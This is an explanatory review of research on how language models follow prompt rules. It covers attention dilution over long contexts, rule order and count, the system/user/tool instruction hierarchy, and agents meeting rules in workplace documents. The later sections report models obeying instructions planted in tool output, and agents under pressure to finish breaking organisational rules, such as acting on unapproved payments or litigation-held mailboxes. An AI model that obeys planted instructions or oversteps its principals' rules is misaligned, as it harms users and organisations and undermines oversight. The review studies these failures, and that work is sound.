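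These results are compatible with a U in untrained networks, because Chowdhury measured how strongly each position can influence the output, while Salvatore and colleagues measured recall, which an untrained network cannot do. The near-perfect scores on their whole-list task show that a model with a causal mask can learn to use the middle of a short list. Wu and colleagues found a U in their small trained networks only when the training data favoured the first and last positions. The architecture probably gives a model a tendency towards a U that training can strengthen or largely overcome, which would explain why retrieval curves vary so much between models.

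### Dilution

Even a rule in a favourable position has to share attention with everything added after it. If a prompt has $P$ tokens, $t$ more tokens follow, and attention is uniform, the prompt's share is

$$\frac{P}{P+t}$$

A 1,000-token prompt then receives 50 per cent of the attention after 1,000 more tokens, about 9 per cent after 10,000 more and 1 per cent after 99,000 more. The bicycle shop's price rule is about a dozen tokens long, so its share after the 24,000-token catalogue would be 0.05 per cent.

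Trained models spread attention very unevenly, and fairly small differences in score can cancel the loss. Because softmax uses exponentials, a token that scores 4.6 points higher than another gets about 99 times its weight. If every token of the 1,000-token prompt had that advantage, the prompt would still get half of the attention after 99,000 further tokens. The score advantage a prompt needs to keep a fixed share of attention grows only with the logarithm of the text's length.

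For retrieval, what fills the context can matter more than its length. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, hid statements such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in longer texts and asked five small open models for the code. With neutral filler, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 96 to 100 per cent of questions correctly at lengths up to 32,000 tokens. When Liu filled the same space with statements in the same format, some of which gave the river a different code, accuracy fell to between 11 and 21 per cent. The contradictions caused most of the drop. In shorter texts where no other statement mentioned the river, models still answered at least 97 per cent correctly.

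The question in this task names the river, which gives the right statement a much higher score. A standing rule usually has no such cue, so neutral text may dilute it more than it dilutes a fact. Liu's experiment didn't test this.

### How fast the trace of a prompt fades

Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, measured the fading inside the model. The title refers to black holes, which keep only a few properties of the matter they formed from. Xiang gave a model two different prompts, $x$ and $x'$, followed by exactly the same text $c$, and compared the hidden states $t$ tokens into that text:

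$$\Delta_l(t)=h_l(x'\circ c,\,t)-h_l(x\circ c,\,t)$$

The symbol $\circ$ joins two texts, and $h_l$ is the hidden state after layer $l$. The *prompt offset* is the difference between the hidden states when the same text follows two different prompts. The text must be the same because, if each prompt had its own continuation, the difference could simply reflect different recent words.

The offset shrank roughly as $t^{-\alpha}$. Uniform attention to the prompt alone would give $\alpha=1$ in a long text. In trained models, $\alpha$ was about 0.55 to 0.7 beyond the first few layers, so each tenfold increase in $t$ left 20 to 28 per cent of the offset. The size of the original difference hardly affected the rate. In the last measured layer of Pythia-160m, a small open model, $\alpha$ was 0.70 for two unrelated sentences and 0.69 for sentences that differed by one word.

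Untrained networks kept the trace longer, with exponents of about 0.2 to 0.5. Xiang explains this by *relay*, in which later tokens absorb information from the prompt and pass it on to tokens after them. In untrained Pythia-160m, relay carried 73 to 97 per cent of the late offset from the second layer on. Relay began to weaken after roughly 0.3 to 1 billion tokens of training, before attention sinks had formed, so sinks cannot have started the fading in this model.

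Xiang also proved an upper limit for the offset in the last of $L$ layers:

$$\lVert\Delta_L(t)\rVert\le C_L\,\frac{P\,(L+\ln t)^{L-1}}{t}$$

The constant $C_L$ depends on the model, but dividing by $t$ eventually outweighs it, so the prompt's direct influence on the next token, given the text so far, approaches zero as the text grows. This limit is informative only when $t$ is far larger than $P\,e^{S}$, where $S$ is the gap between the highest and lowest attention scores. In the early layers of trained Pythia-160m, $e^{S}$ is typically more than 10 million. Even with a 28-token prompt, the text would have to be hundreds of times longer than a million-token context window. The theorem therefore neither predicts nor contradicts the measured exponents.

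To test whether dilution causes the fading, Xiang raised the attention scores of the prompt's tokens by $\gamma\ln\frac{q+1}{P}$, where $q$ is the position of the current token and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the boost. As a control, Xiang gave the same boost to an equally long stretch at the start of the shared text. The table shows the exponent in layer 11 of Pythia-160m and the rise in the model's perplexity on ordinary text.

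| Strength $\gamma$ | Exponent, prompt boosted | Rise in perplexity | Exponent, control boosted | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | none | 0.65 | none |
| 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.7% | 0.64 | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 2.6% | 0.63 | 1.3% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 16.1% | 0.53 | 10.3% |

Boosting attention to the prompt slowed the fading much more than boosting attention to other text did. Tuning the boost separately for each attention head stopped the fading but raised perplexity by at least 140 per cent. This is good evidence that the fading in this model depends on dilution, although changing attention this way means the network no longer works as it did in training.

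The boost also made the models more likely to follow an instruction. Xiang told Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct in its system prompt to answer only in French and had it write 2,048 tokens. With the boost at half strength, the share of responses entirely in French rose from 31 to 94 per cent. For the 1.5-billion-parameter version, the boost raised it from 84 per cent to between 94 and 100. A constant boost of the same average size worked just as well, so the benefit came from extra attention to the instruction rather than from matching the dilution curve. In eight-turn conversations, 78 per cent stayed in French without a boost and 84 to 91 per cent with one, but there were only 32 conversations per condition, so the difference could be due to chance.

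A prompt can also keep influencing a model through the text the model has already written. When models wrote freely, a simple classifier could still identify the prompt's language from the text 512 tokens later, with 81 to 84 per cent accuracy, but not the prompt's details or genre. French text makes more French text likely, even if little of the prompt remains in the hidden states. Once a model starts following a rule about language or tone, its own text may therefore help it continue. The shop's rule about admitting uncertainty doesn't get this help in a conversation where the model has been sure of every answer, because no earlier text shows the model following it.

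These exponents may not hold for a commercial assistant. The largest model tested had 1.5 billion weights, the prompts in the main tests averaged about 30 tokens or fewer, and no measurement went beyond about 2,000 tokens. In the Qwen models, the fading slowed in many layers towards the end of that range, and Xiang could only partly explain why. All the offset measurements used models that had not been trained to follow instructions. The shared texts were Wikipedia passages unrelated to the prompts, so retaining the prompt would have done little to help a model predict them, whereas a model trained to obey its system prompt needs to retain it.

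### Attention to a rule is not compliance

Measuring how much attention a rule receives may help show whether it still works, but the evidence is limited. In Liu's results, the attention left on the right statement explained 35 to 58 per cent of the variation in how much probability the models lost on the correct answer, while the logarithm of text length explained at most 8 per cent. Where no statement contradicted the right one, attention explained only 2 to 10 per cent. Liu didn't test whether changing the attention changed the answers. The relationship also had a threshold. Qwen2.5-1.5B could lose about half of the attention it gave the statement in a short text with almost no effect, but got worse quickly beyond that point.

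For rules, the link between attention and influence is even weaker. Some of the attention on a prompt goes to sinks, which are tokens that receive high weight regardless of their meaning. Attention weights also don't measure what a token's value vector contains, and a large weight on a vector with little relevant information has little effect. Attention can also understate a rule's influence, because the rule can act through later tokens that have absorbed it while its own tokens receive almost no attention. In Pythia-160m, attention to the prompt predicted how fast the offset faded only during a short period early in training.

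Extra attention to a rule does not always make the model follow it. When Xiang increased attention to the French instruction in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the share of long responses whose second half discussed the instruction itself rose from 19 per cent to between 56 and 69 per cent.

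## Does a rule's place in a list of rules change whether it is followed?

Developers can easily move a rule up or down a list in a prompt, and since 2025 several researchers have tested whether this changes how often models follow the rule. Some found differences of five points or more between orders, while others found no difference they could distinguish from chance.

### Lists where order mattered

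Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, took 200 writing tasks, attached seven rules to each, and presented the same rules in 12 different orders. They first measured how hard each type of rule was by counting how often models broke it. They then scored each order by how closely it ran from hardest to easiest:

$$\text{difficulty index}=\frac{N_{\text{con}}-N_{\text{dis}}}{n(n-1)/2}$$

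Here $n$ is the number of rules, $N_{\text{con}}$ is the number of pairs in which the harder rule comes first, and $N_{\text{dis}}$ is the number in which the easier rule comes first. The index is 1 when the list runs from hardest to easiest and −1 when it runs from easiest to hardest. Seven rules make 21 pairs, so swapping two adjacent rules changes the index by about 0.1.

Most of the six models did better with the hardest rules first. Llama-3-8B's per-rule rate rose from 53.3 to 61.0 per cent, and Qwen2.5-7B gained about five points. The effect on Llama-3-8B depended heavily on the type of rule:

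| Type of rule | Kept, easiest first | Kept, hardest first | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language of the response | 28.2% | 67.1% | +38.9 |
| Punctuation | 23.3% | 53.1% | +29.8 |
| Upper or lower case | 49.6% | 59.2% | +9.6 |
| Keywords | 68.6% | 77.2% | +8.6 |
| Format | 71.1% | 78.0% | +6.9 |
| Length | 27.5% | 30.0% | +2.5 |
| Opening and closing words | 62.9% | 57.4% | −5.5 |
| Required content | 81.2% | 74.6% | −6.6 |

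Much of this would follow if the model gave more weight to early rules, because hard rules can improve more when they move forward than easy rules can decline when they move back. But this can't explain everything, since keyword and format rules are fairly easy and also improved. Length rules were among the hardest and hardly changed, probably because the model is bad at counting its own words wherever the rule appears.

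When the researchers gave the rules one at a time over several turns, the two Llama-3 models gained about 25 points from having the hardest first. The reason seems to be different here, because Llama-3-8B tended to stop following the rules it had been given first. With the easiest rules first, its final response kept the rules on opening and closing words only 10.8 per cent of the time, against 62.9 per cent when all the rules came in one prompt. It kept the length rules, which came late in that order, 62.6 per cent of the time, against 27.5 per cent in a single prompt.

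Much longer lists can also produce an order effect. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) asked 20 models to write a business report following 10 to 500 rules, each requiring the report to include a particular word. They divided the error rate for the last third of the list by that for the first third, so a ratio above 1 means more errors on later rules. The ratio was close to 1 with few rules and peaked at 150 to 200 rules. Above 300 rules, it fell to between 1.0 and 1.5 for most models. Jaroslawicz and colleagues conclude that models given too many rules stop favouring early ones and fail more evenly across the list.

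However, a ratio can shrink while the gap grows. A model that misses 2 per cent of early rules and 4 per cent of late ones has a ratio of 2 and a gap of 2 percentage points. If it misses 40 and 52 per cent, the ratio falls to 1.3 but the gap grows to 12 points. So late rules may have been at just as great a disadvantage in the longest lists.

These scores are out of date. The best model in 2025 included 68 per cent of 500 required words. *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*, a 2026 post by Arize, which sells monitoring tools for AI applications, found that newer models included all 500. GPT-5.5 stayed at about 99 per cent up to 5,000 words, apart from one dip, while DeepSeek V4 Pro began to drop words at around 750. Arize also reran three of the original models and got curves similar to those from 2025, so the improvement doesn't come from an easier test. It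 did not compare early and late rules, so the peak at 150 to 200 rules may have moved to a much higher number or disappeared.

Whether rules work better early or late in a list may depend on the model. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote 4,000 prompts for marketing emails, product reviews and similar texts. Each prompt had up to 20 rules that a company might set, such as keeping sentences under 25 words. Most of the five models followed early rules better, but Claude and Gemini followed late ones better.

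The measure they define favours early rules because it averages compliance at position $p$ over all prompts with at least $p$ rules. The average for the first rule therefore includes lists of every length, while the average for the twentieth includes only lists of 20. Suppose every extra rule lowered compliance by one point across the whole list, and order made no difference. The first rule would still appear to have a 9.5-point advantage over the twentieth, because its lists would average 10.5 rules. This flaw can't create an advantage for late rules, so the result for Claude and Gemini is more convincing.

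*Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews an older experiment with a similar split between models. Li and others (not the team behind *MGAL*) asked models to write texts containing up to 20 listed words. GPT-4 and Llama-2-13B used words near the start of the list more often, while Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B used words near the end more often.

### One rule at five positions

McMillan's study of coding assistants found no such preference. Claude models wrote 16,050 functions in 1,650 sessions, but McMillan used only 250 of those sessions, all with Claude Sonnet 4.6, to compare five positions in a 250-line file. The rest varied the file's length, the number of files, the presence of a contradicting rule, the model or the codebase.

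Sonnet 4.6 added the required comment to 67.7 per cent of functions when the rule was at line 2, 63.2 per cent when it was at line 63, 64.0 per cent at lines 128 and 187, and 61.8 per cent at line 250. If position had no effect, chance would produce differences at least this large about 83 per cent of the time. There was also no sign of a dip in the middle.

McMillan concludes that the design rules out only effects above about six points, but even that is too strong for the comparison between top and bottom. The observed gap was 5.9 points, with a margin of error of about 5.9 points either way, so this comparison alone is compatible with anything from no advantage for the top line to one of about 12 points. The main statistical model, which accounts for differences between tasks and sessions, gives less reason to suspect a steady decline. Still, McMillan had good evidence of no effect only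 for the file's length and for contradicting rules; for position, the study just failed to find one.

The file was two to three thousand tokens long, and McMillan suggests that a U-shape might appear in longer ones. But GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy on factual questions varied by more than 20 points in prompts of about 3,000 tokens, so the file's short length probably doesn't fully explain why no U-shape appeared.

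The task and the model affected compliance much more than the rule's line number did. Compliance ranged from 45.1 per cent when the assistant reworked an existing sidebar to 84.4 per cent when it built a button. Those tasks differ greatly in size, but compliance on the sidebar was also 26 points lower than on a new analytics page that needed a similar number of functions. Under the same conditions, Claude Opus 4.6 added the comment to 54.9 per cent of functions and Sonnet 4.6 added it to 67.7 per cent.

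The rule's position in the file had no detectable effect, but compliance varied with a function's place in the session. The odds of compliance fell by an average of 5.6 per cent with each further function the assistant wrote. For example, if one function had an 80 per cent chance of carrying the comment (odds of 4 to 1), the chance ten functions later would be about 69 per cent (odds of about 2.2 to 1).

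That average combines tasks with different results. The odds fell by about 17 per cent with each additional function on the analytics page and 4.5 per cent on the sidebar, but showed no overall trend when the assistant added a login system. In sessions with at least one lapse, the first typically came at the fourth function, and the assistant still added the comment to 55 per cent of later functions. On the analytics page, compliance in files for interface components fell from 98 per cent in the first three functions to 14 per cent from the sixteenth on, but it stayed high throughout in files for whole pages and layouts.

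McMillan noticed the decline only while analysing the data, so it still needs an experiment designed to test it. The change was in the same direction with Opus 4.6 and on a second, larger codebase. But the decline may not mean that the rule loses influence as the session goes on, because the assistant also wrote different kinds of functions early and late in the session.

### Shuffled lists

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) looked for an order effect by shuffling many lists of rules and checking whether compliance depended on each rule's position. It tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each prompt asked for a short text and gave up to 12 rules, drawn from 36 types that a program could check. Vasileva calculated the correlation between a rule's position and its compliance rate for each list length. These correlations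 averaged 0.029 in size, and their direction varied, with late rules doing slightly better in lists of 3 and 11 and early rules doing slightly better in lists of 5 and 10. Position explained less than 0.1 per cent of the variation in compliance.

That sounds like nothing at all, but small correlations can hide noticeable gaps when each outcome is a pass or a fail. If compliance changes steadily along a list of $k$ rules, the gap between the first and last is

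$$\text{gap}=\rho\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{12(k-1)}{k+1}}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of compliance, which can't exceed 0.5. In a list of seven, a correlation of 0.029 allows a gap of up to four points. The largest correlation, 0.073 in lists of five, allows one of up to ten. Since the direction changed from length to length, these gaps don't add up to a general preference for either end. They do mean that the test can't exclude an effect of a few points.

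### The number of rules

Adding rules has a much clearer effect than reordering them. Some of it is arithmetic. If a model keeps each of 80 rules 98 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the chance of a flawless response is

$$0.98^{80}\approx0.20$$

To follow all 80 rules in 95 per cent of its responses, the model would have to follow each rule 99.94 per cent of the time. Reordering the rules hardly helps. If the model follows each of the first 40 rules 99 per cent of the time and each of the last 40 rules 97 per cent of the time, it still follows all 80 in only about 20 per cent of its responses. The order then affects which rules the model breaks, but not how often it breaks at least one.

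Models do worse than this arithmetic suggests, because they also follow each rule less reliably as the list grows. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) gave five models between 10 and 160 rules for a short essay. The table compares the share of responses that followed every rule with the share expected if the models had followed each rule as reliably as they did in a list of ten.

| Number of rules | Claude Sonnet 5, observed | Claude Sonnet 5, expected | Gemini 3.5 Flash, observed | Gemini 3.5 Flash, expected |
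|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93.8% | 93.8% | 91.9% | 91.9% |
| 20 | 75.0% | 88.0% | 82.5% | 84.5% |
| 40 | 23.8% | 77.4% | 31.2% | 71.3% |
| 80 | 0.0% | 59.9% | 1.9% | 50.9% |

The other three models also fell to zero or nearly zero by 80 rules. Moving the whole list from the system prompt to the user's message helped some models and hurt others, but did not prevent the drop in any of them.

Every prompt included the same five rules, which set the essay's length, number of paragraphs, first word and closing sentence, and banned exclamation marks. All the other rules required or banned particular words. Eliav found the same collapse in compliance when counting only the five fixed rules, so the word rules made those five harder to follow. This may be because it is difficult to fit dozens of required words into an essay of limited length.

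Vasileva measured the decline per rule. Averaged over the 15 models, the per-rule rate in a list of $k$ rules was close to

$$72.0\%\times0.922^{\,k-1}$$

With eight rules, models followed each one about 41 per cent of the time and followed all eight in 5.7 per cent of responses. The share of responses that followed every rule fell below 50 per cent at seven rules for GPT-5.5, the best model, and at three or fewer for 12 of the 15 models. However, stray reasoning text in the answers lowered the scores of three models.

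In lists of the same length, knowing that a model had broken one rule hardly helped predict whether it had broken another. The exceptions were mostly rules that depend on the same feature of the text, such as the number of sentences. Because this comparison holds list length fixed, longer lists could still make every rule harder to follow.

As lists grew longer, compliance fell far more for some types of rule than for others. Models obeyed a ban on a single word 98 per cent of the time when it was the only rule, and 90 per cent of the time on average across all list lengths. For a rule that fixed the number of paragraphs, compliance fell from nearly 100 to 40 per cent. Vasileva found that compliance fell fastest for rules a model must keep track of throughout its response.

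This helps explain why GPT-5.5 can include 99 per cent of 5,000 required words but can't reliably follow seven mixed rules. If it followed each of the seven 99 per cent of the time, 93 per cent of its responses would follow all seven. Developers therefore can't use a limit measured in keywords to work out how many rules about structure or style a model can follow in one prompt.

Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, attribute part of the decline to tension between rules, which grows as more are added. Llama-3.3-70B followed 88 per cent of its rules when given two and 66 per cent when given ten, even though the researchers had removed outright contradictions. To measure the remaining tension, they gave the model each pair of rules on its own and counted how often it broke at least one of them. Their conflict score for a whole list rose from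 0.24 with two rules to 2.03 with ten.

But the score adds up the failures of all pairs and divides only by the number of rules, so it rises with the length of the list even if no pair gets harder. When the score is divided by the number of other rules each rule is paired with, it stays between 0.22 and 0.24 at every length. The score also counts failures that occur because one rule is hard to follow on its own. Tension between rules may well be real, but this score is weak evidence that it causes the decline.

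Kutomanov argues that most tests of this kind don't separate the effect of adding rules from the effect of making the task harder. For example, two older models followed a 79-character limit on lines of code 97 and 99 per cent of the time when it was the only rule, but only 2 and 20 per cent when it came with five other style rules. It's impossible to tell how much of that drop comes from the models' limits and how much from the harder task.

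To separate them, Kutomanov used rules that cannot interfere with each other. Each rule told GPT-4o mini to replace one word with another in a meaningless text, and a program checked 642,430 replacements. The model could handle about 37 or 38 rules while getting 95 per cent of replacements right, or 18 to 19 when every word needed replacing. So compliance falls as the number of rules grows, even when the rules don't interfere with each other. However, GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024, and a company's rules on price, length and tone nearly always apply to the same text.

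### Why the studies disagree about order

The number of rules explains some of the disagreement. Jaroslawicz and colleagues found almost no bias in short lists, which fits Vasileva's results. Zeng and colleagues found an effect with only seven rules, but Llama-3-8B followed all seven in fewer than 4 per cent of responses, so even this short list was too hard for it. Order may matter most when a model struggles to follow the list, however long it is. But most of Vasileva's models also struggled, and they showed no consistent order effect.

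Differences between models could account for that. Vasileva's correlations combine all 15 models, so a preference for early rules in some would cancel a preference for late rules in others. Purpura and colleagues found a split of this kind. Even a single model can favor different positions in different experiments. Llama-3-8B used words from late in the list more often in the experiment that Kutomanov reviews, but followed language and punctuation rules far better when Zeng and colleagues put the hardest rules first.

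That reversal suggests that the type of rule and the task also matter. Two of the eight types of rule had the largest gains in Zeng and colleagues' experiment, so a study that moves a single rule, as McMillan's did, may happen to choose one whose position matters little. In the keyword tests, a model might work through the list as it writes and finish the report before it reaches the last words. That explanation wouldn't apply to a rule that requires a comment at the start of every function.

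The null results make a large general effect of order unlikely for current models given up to about a dozen rules. A particular model could still show a gap of around five points in either direction. For lists of hundreds of rules, the only evidence on order comes from models much less capable than current ones. The bicycle shop needn't worry about which of its two rules comes first. A company with a hundred rules could test different orders on its own model, but shortening the list would probably help more.

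Order may matter more when two pieces of text contradict each other. Fitch (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, gave Gemma 4-e4b, a small open model from Google, two short notes that recommended different options and asked it which to use. In all ten versions of the test, putting a note first rather than second raised the odds that the model would choose its option, by a factor of 1.4 to 5.9 depending on how the notes were worded and labelled. But when labels presented one note as an official guideline and the other as a recent update, the labels had about four times as much influence as order.

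McMillan found that a contradiction between files did not reduce compliance. Compliance with a rule asking for one specific comment was 63.7 per cent without a second file's general ban on such comments and 64.1 per cent with it. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Sonnet 4.6 is a far stronger model than Gemma 4-e4b and the ban was less specific than the rule. A developer whose rules can clash would still do better to write down which one takes priority than to rely on their order.

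## Does it matter whether a rule comes from the system prompt, the user or a document?

Moving a rule from the system prompt to a user message changes its position and also gives it less authority, because AI companies train chat models to prioritize the system prompt over user messages. The effects of these two changes are easy to confuse.

### The instruction hierarchy

In 2024, Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed the *instruction hierarchy*, a ranking of the sources of text in a model's context, and trained models to follow the higher source when two conflict. *IHEval*, by Zhang and colleagues, ranks system messages highest, followed by user messages, earlier conversation and tool outputs. If a customer of the bicycle shop asks for prices without tax, the model should still include tax, because the instruction to include it is in the shop's system prompt.

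OpenAI had tested only its own models, using unreleased safety data, so Zhang and colleagues wrote a public test of 3,538 examples. In one example, the system prompt tells the model to extract the verbs from the user's text, but the user's message asks for a Spanish translation. Each of the nine tasks also has a version without the contradiction and one that puts everything in a single user message. The table shows average scores out of 100.

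| Model | Single message | Several channels, no conflict | Several channels, conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.9 | 91.0 | 70.0 |
| Qwen-2 72B | 87.6 | 85.7 | 47.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 89.6 | 84.2 | 44.3 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 85.9 | 85.1 | 30.7 |
| Mistral Large | 87.5 | 86.3 | 29.4 |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | 92.3 | 78.8 | 14.0 |

Most of these models scored only slightly lower when the instructions were spread over several channels, but all of them scored much lower when the instructions contradicted each other. Zhang and colleagues think GPT-4o did best because of OpenAI's training, although GPT-4o mini did worse than Qwen-2 72B. The tone of the instructions also affected scores, which it shouldn't if models rank instructions by source. In the verb task, the average score across models fell from 31.8 to 9.3 when the user's contrary request became more insistent.

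Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) tested simpler contradictions in *Control Illusion*, such as a system prompt that requires at least ten sentences and a user message that requires fewer than five. They combined 100 writing tasks with six such pairs of rules and put each rule in the system prompt half the time. Six models from 2024 followed a single rule 74.8 to 90.8 per cent of the time. When two rules clashed, they followed the system prompt's rule in only 9.6 per cent (Qwen2.5-7B) to 45.8 per cent (GPT-4o mini) of responses. In short prompts, stating in the system prompt that the model must always follow the rule raised GPT-4o's figure from 47.0 to 63.8 per cent.

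The models were also biased towards certain rules. For instance, when the same message contained one rule requiring lower case and another requiring capitals, all six favoured lower case. In the 2026 conference version of the paper, Geng and colleagues add that appeals to authority, expertise or consensus influenced models more than the division into system and user messages did.

Newer models keep to the ranking much better, at least when the user contradicts the system prompt. McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), of the security company HiddenLayer, tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts in *IH-Benchmark*. On average, models upheld the system prompt against the user in 84.6 per cent of cases, and the user's request against instructions planted in tool output in 69.6 per cent. Models that did well on the first test didn't always do well on the second. Grok 4.20 scored 92.7 per cent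 against users but 61.2 per cent against tool output. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every planted instruction, while Qwen 3 235B resisted only 5.4 per cent.

Models were better at refusing harmful actions than at ignoring small requests. They resisted planted instructions to close other customers' support tickets 94.0 per cent of the time, but those to change the language of the response only 45.9 per cent of the time. A request for another language may not contradict anything the user said, which could make it harder to recognise as planted.

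When the system prompt also explicitly told these models to ignore attempts to override a rule, their average compliance rose from 78.3 to 93.2 per cent. In *IHEval*, a general statement of which instructions take priority raised LLaMA-3.1-70B's score only from 14.0 to 17.1.

Judge models can also get the hierarchy wrong. According to *IF-RewardBench* (2026), they tend to prefer responses that follow the user and break the system prompt. On examples adapted from *IHEval*, most of them did significantly worse than random guessing. Training a model with such judges could accidentally weaken the hierarchy.

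### Authority or order?

High scores on these tests don't prove that models recognise authority. The system prompt came first, then the user's message, then tool output. A model whose choices didn't depend on the source would still do well if it always favoured the earliest instruction, and badly if it always favoured the latest.

One *IHEval* task suggests that many older models favoured the latest instruction. Models followed formatting rules in the current user message 84.2 per cent of the time when the previous turn contained contrary instructions. They followed formatting rules in the system prompt 17.7 per cent of the time when the current user message contradicted them. A later user instruction should replace an earlier one, but not the system prompt.

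Training can also teach a model to treat text as authoritative because of its position. *The Illusion of Role Separation* (2025) found that models learning to tell system text from user text used the type of task and closeness to the start of the text as shortcuts. A model that relies on closeness to the start may treat whatever comes first as the system prompt. Models separated the two roles substantially better when the position numbers they receive with their tokens were changed to make the roles easier to distinguish.

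An experiment can separate rank from order by presenting the same two instructions in the same order without the difference in rank. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) does this by removing the role markers and joining everything into plain text. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, put both instructions in one user message. They used 41 pairs of incompatible rules and measured how much more often the first rule won when it was in the system prompt:

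$$\text{authority effect}=P(\text{first rule wins}\mid\text{system, then user})-P(\text{first rule wins}\mid\text{both in user message})$$

A model that looks only at order would have an authority effect of zero. The eight models they tested differed widely:

| Model | Authority effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | +45 |
| gpt-oss-20b | +20 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | +19 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +2 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | −3 |
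| Qwen2.5-7B | −15 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −29 |

Gemma 3 27B serves as a check because its chat template has no system role and adds the system text to the user's message. Its effect should therefore be close to zero, and it is. Among the three Gemma 4 models, the effect grew with size. All eight models followed each rule at least 94 per cent of the time when nothing contradicted it, so an inability to follow some rules doesn't explain the differences.

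The negative values are harder to explain. The two Llama models followed the first rule less often when it was in the system prompt than when it was at the start of the user's message, so a preference for the latest instruction can't be the whole reason they favor the user's rule. They may have learned to give system text less weight. But the task was always in the user's message, so moving a rule to the system prompt also separated it from the task, and the control doesn't rule out that this separation caused the drop.

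### When the instructions agree

Most rules in a system prompt never conflict with a request. The bicycle shop's customers seldom object to seeing tax in the price, so the shop mainly needs to know whether the model applies the rule more reliably when it comes from the system prompt, the user or a document.

Eliav tested this by moving the list of 160 rules for a short essay from the system prompt to the user's message. The rules still came before the essay task, and the system prompt was empty, so only the channel changed. The move raised the per-rule rate by 6.6 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5.1 for a Qwen model with 35 billion weights. It lowered the rate by 8.7 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 1.8 for a Qwen model with 27 billion weights, and made no detectable difference for Claude Sonnet 5.

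Each of these comparisons uses 80 essays per channel. Eliav's margins of error appear to treat all 160 checks on an essay as independent, which makes them too narrow, so the 1.8-point difference could easily be chance. Some of Gemini's responses to long lists also contained fragments of its hidden reasoning instead of the essay, which may have affected its result. There is still no sign that the system prompt is generally the better place for a long list.

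Zhang and colleagues found in *IHEval* that putting formatting rules in the system prompt slightly reduced average compliance across models, from 85.9 per cent when the rules came with the request to 83.5 per cent. Compliance fell to 79.6 per cent when an earlier exchange also separated the rules from the request. GPT-4o stayed between 86 and 87 per cent in all three conditions, while Claude 3 Sonnet fell from 83.9 to 69.5.

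Models that speak show a much larger gap. Lin, Chiang and Lee (2025), in *Style Amnesia*, told such models to keep one speaking style throughout a conversation. They put the instruction either in the system prompt or in the first user message and held 100 conversations for each style. This table gives the percentage of first replies in the requested style:

| Style | GPT-4o, user message | GPT-4o, system prompt | GPT-4o mini, user message | GPT-4o mini, system prompt |
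|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian accent | 100 | 50 | 89 | 0 |
| Sad | 78 | 39 | 85 | 33 |
| Angry | 31 | 5 | 39 | 3 |
| Slow | 100 | 56 | 99 | 62 |
| Fast | 89 | 62 | 87 | 54 |

For speed, a model passed if it spoke faster or slower, as instructed, than in its normal reading of the same text, so a score near 50 per cent means the rule had little effect. Step-Audio 2 mini, an open model, also did worse on most styles when the instruction was in the system prompt, though it produced the Indian accent 32 per cent of the time with the instruction in either position.

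These were the first replies, so the rule's effect had no time to weaken over the conversation. The text version of GPT-4o followed formatting rules equally well from both places, which suggests that the speech models' problem is specific to speaking style. Their training may have included few system prompts that set a tone of voice, but OpenAI doesn't publish the data needed to check this.

### Rules that an agent finds in a document

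Many workplace rules are in handbooks and procedures rather than in the system prompt or a user's request. An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools, comes across them partway through the job. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Unfinished-Bench*, measured how often agents break such rules. They built seven fictional organisations with staff directories, internal documents, chat messages and tools for doing the work. In each of 97 scenarios, the agent could complete its task only by acting on something that a rule protected, such as a payment that lacked the necessary approval or mailboxes that the organisation had to keep for a lawsuit.

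Each scenario had three versions. In the first, the user stated the rule along with the task. In the second, the rule appeared only in an internal document that the task pointed the agent to. The third had no rule and permitted the action. Nobody was available to grant an exception, so an agent that followed the rule could not complete the task. A program checked the tools' records to see whether the agent had changed the protected item.

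Lee and colleagues tested 12 open models in 13,968 runs, with and without pressure to finish. Under pressure, the system prompt told the agent to keep working until the task was complete, and the user's message ended with a similar sentence. If the agent stopped early, an automatic message told it to continue, up to six times. The table shows the percentage of runs in which agents broke the rule.

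| Model | User states rule | Document states rule | User states rule, pressure | Document states rule, pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 models | 4.7 | 32.2 | 8.5 | 43.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 12.9 | 64.9 | 15.5 | 89.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.5 | 66.0 | 12.4 | 80.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.5 | 5.7 | 1.5 | 14.4 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

Without pressure, six models broke the document's rule in 50 to 66 per cent of runs and the other six in 0.5 to 6.2 per cent, so no model was close to the average for documents. All 12 broke the rule more often when it was in a document, but for GLM 5.3 the difference was a single run out of 194. When no rule forbade the action, GLM 5.3 took it in 94 per cent of runs, so its few violations weren't simply due to a tendency not to act.

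In half of the cases where only the agent under pressure broke the rule, it did so before receiving any automatic message, so the instructions at the start were enough to cause the violation. Messages that gave the agent another turn without telling it to continue made a significant difference in only one of 24 comparisons.

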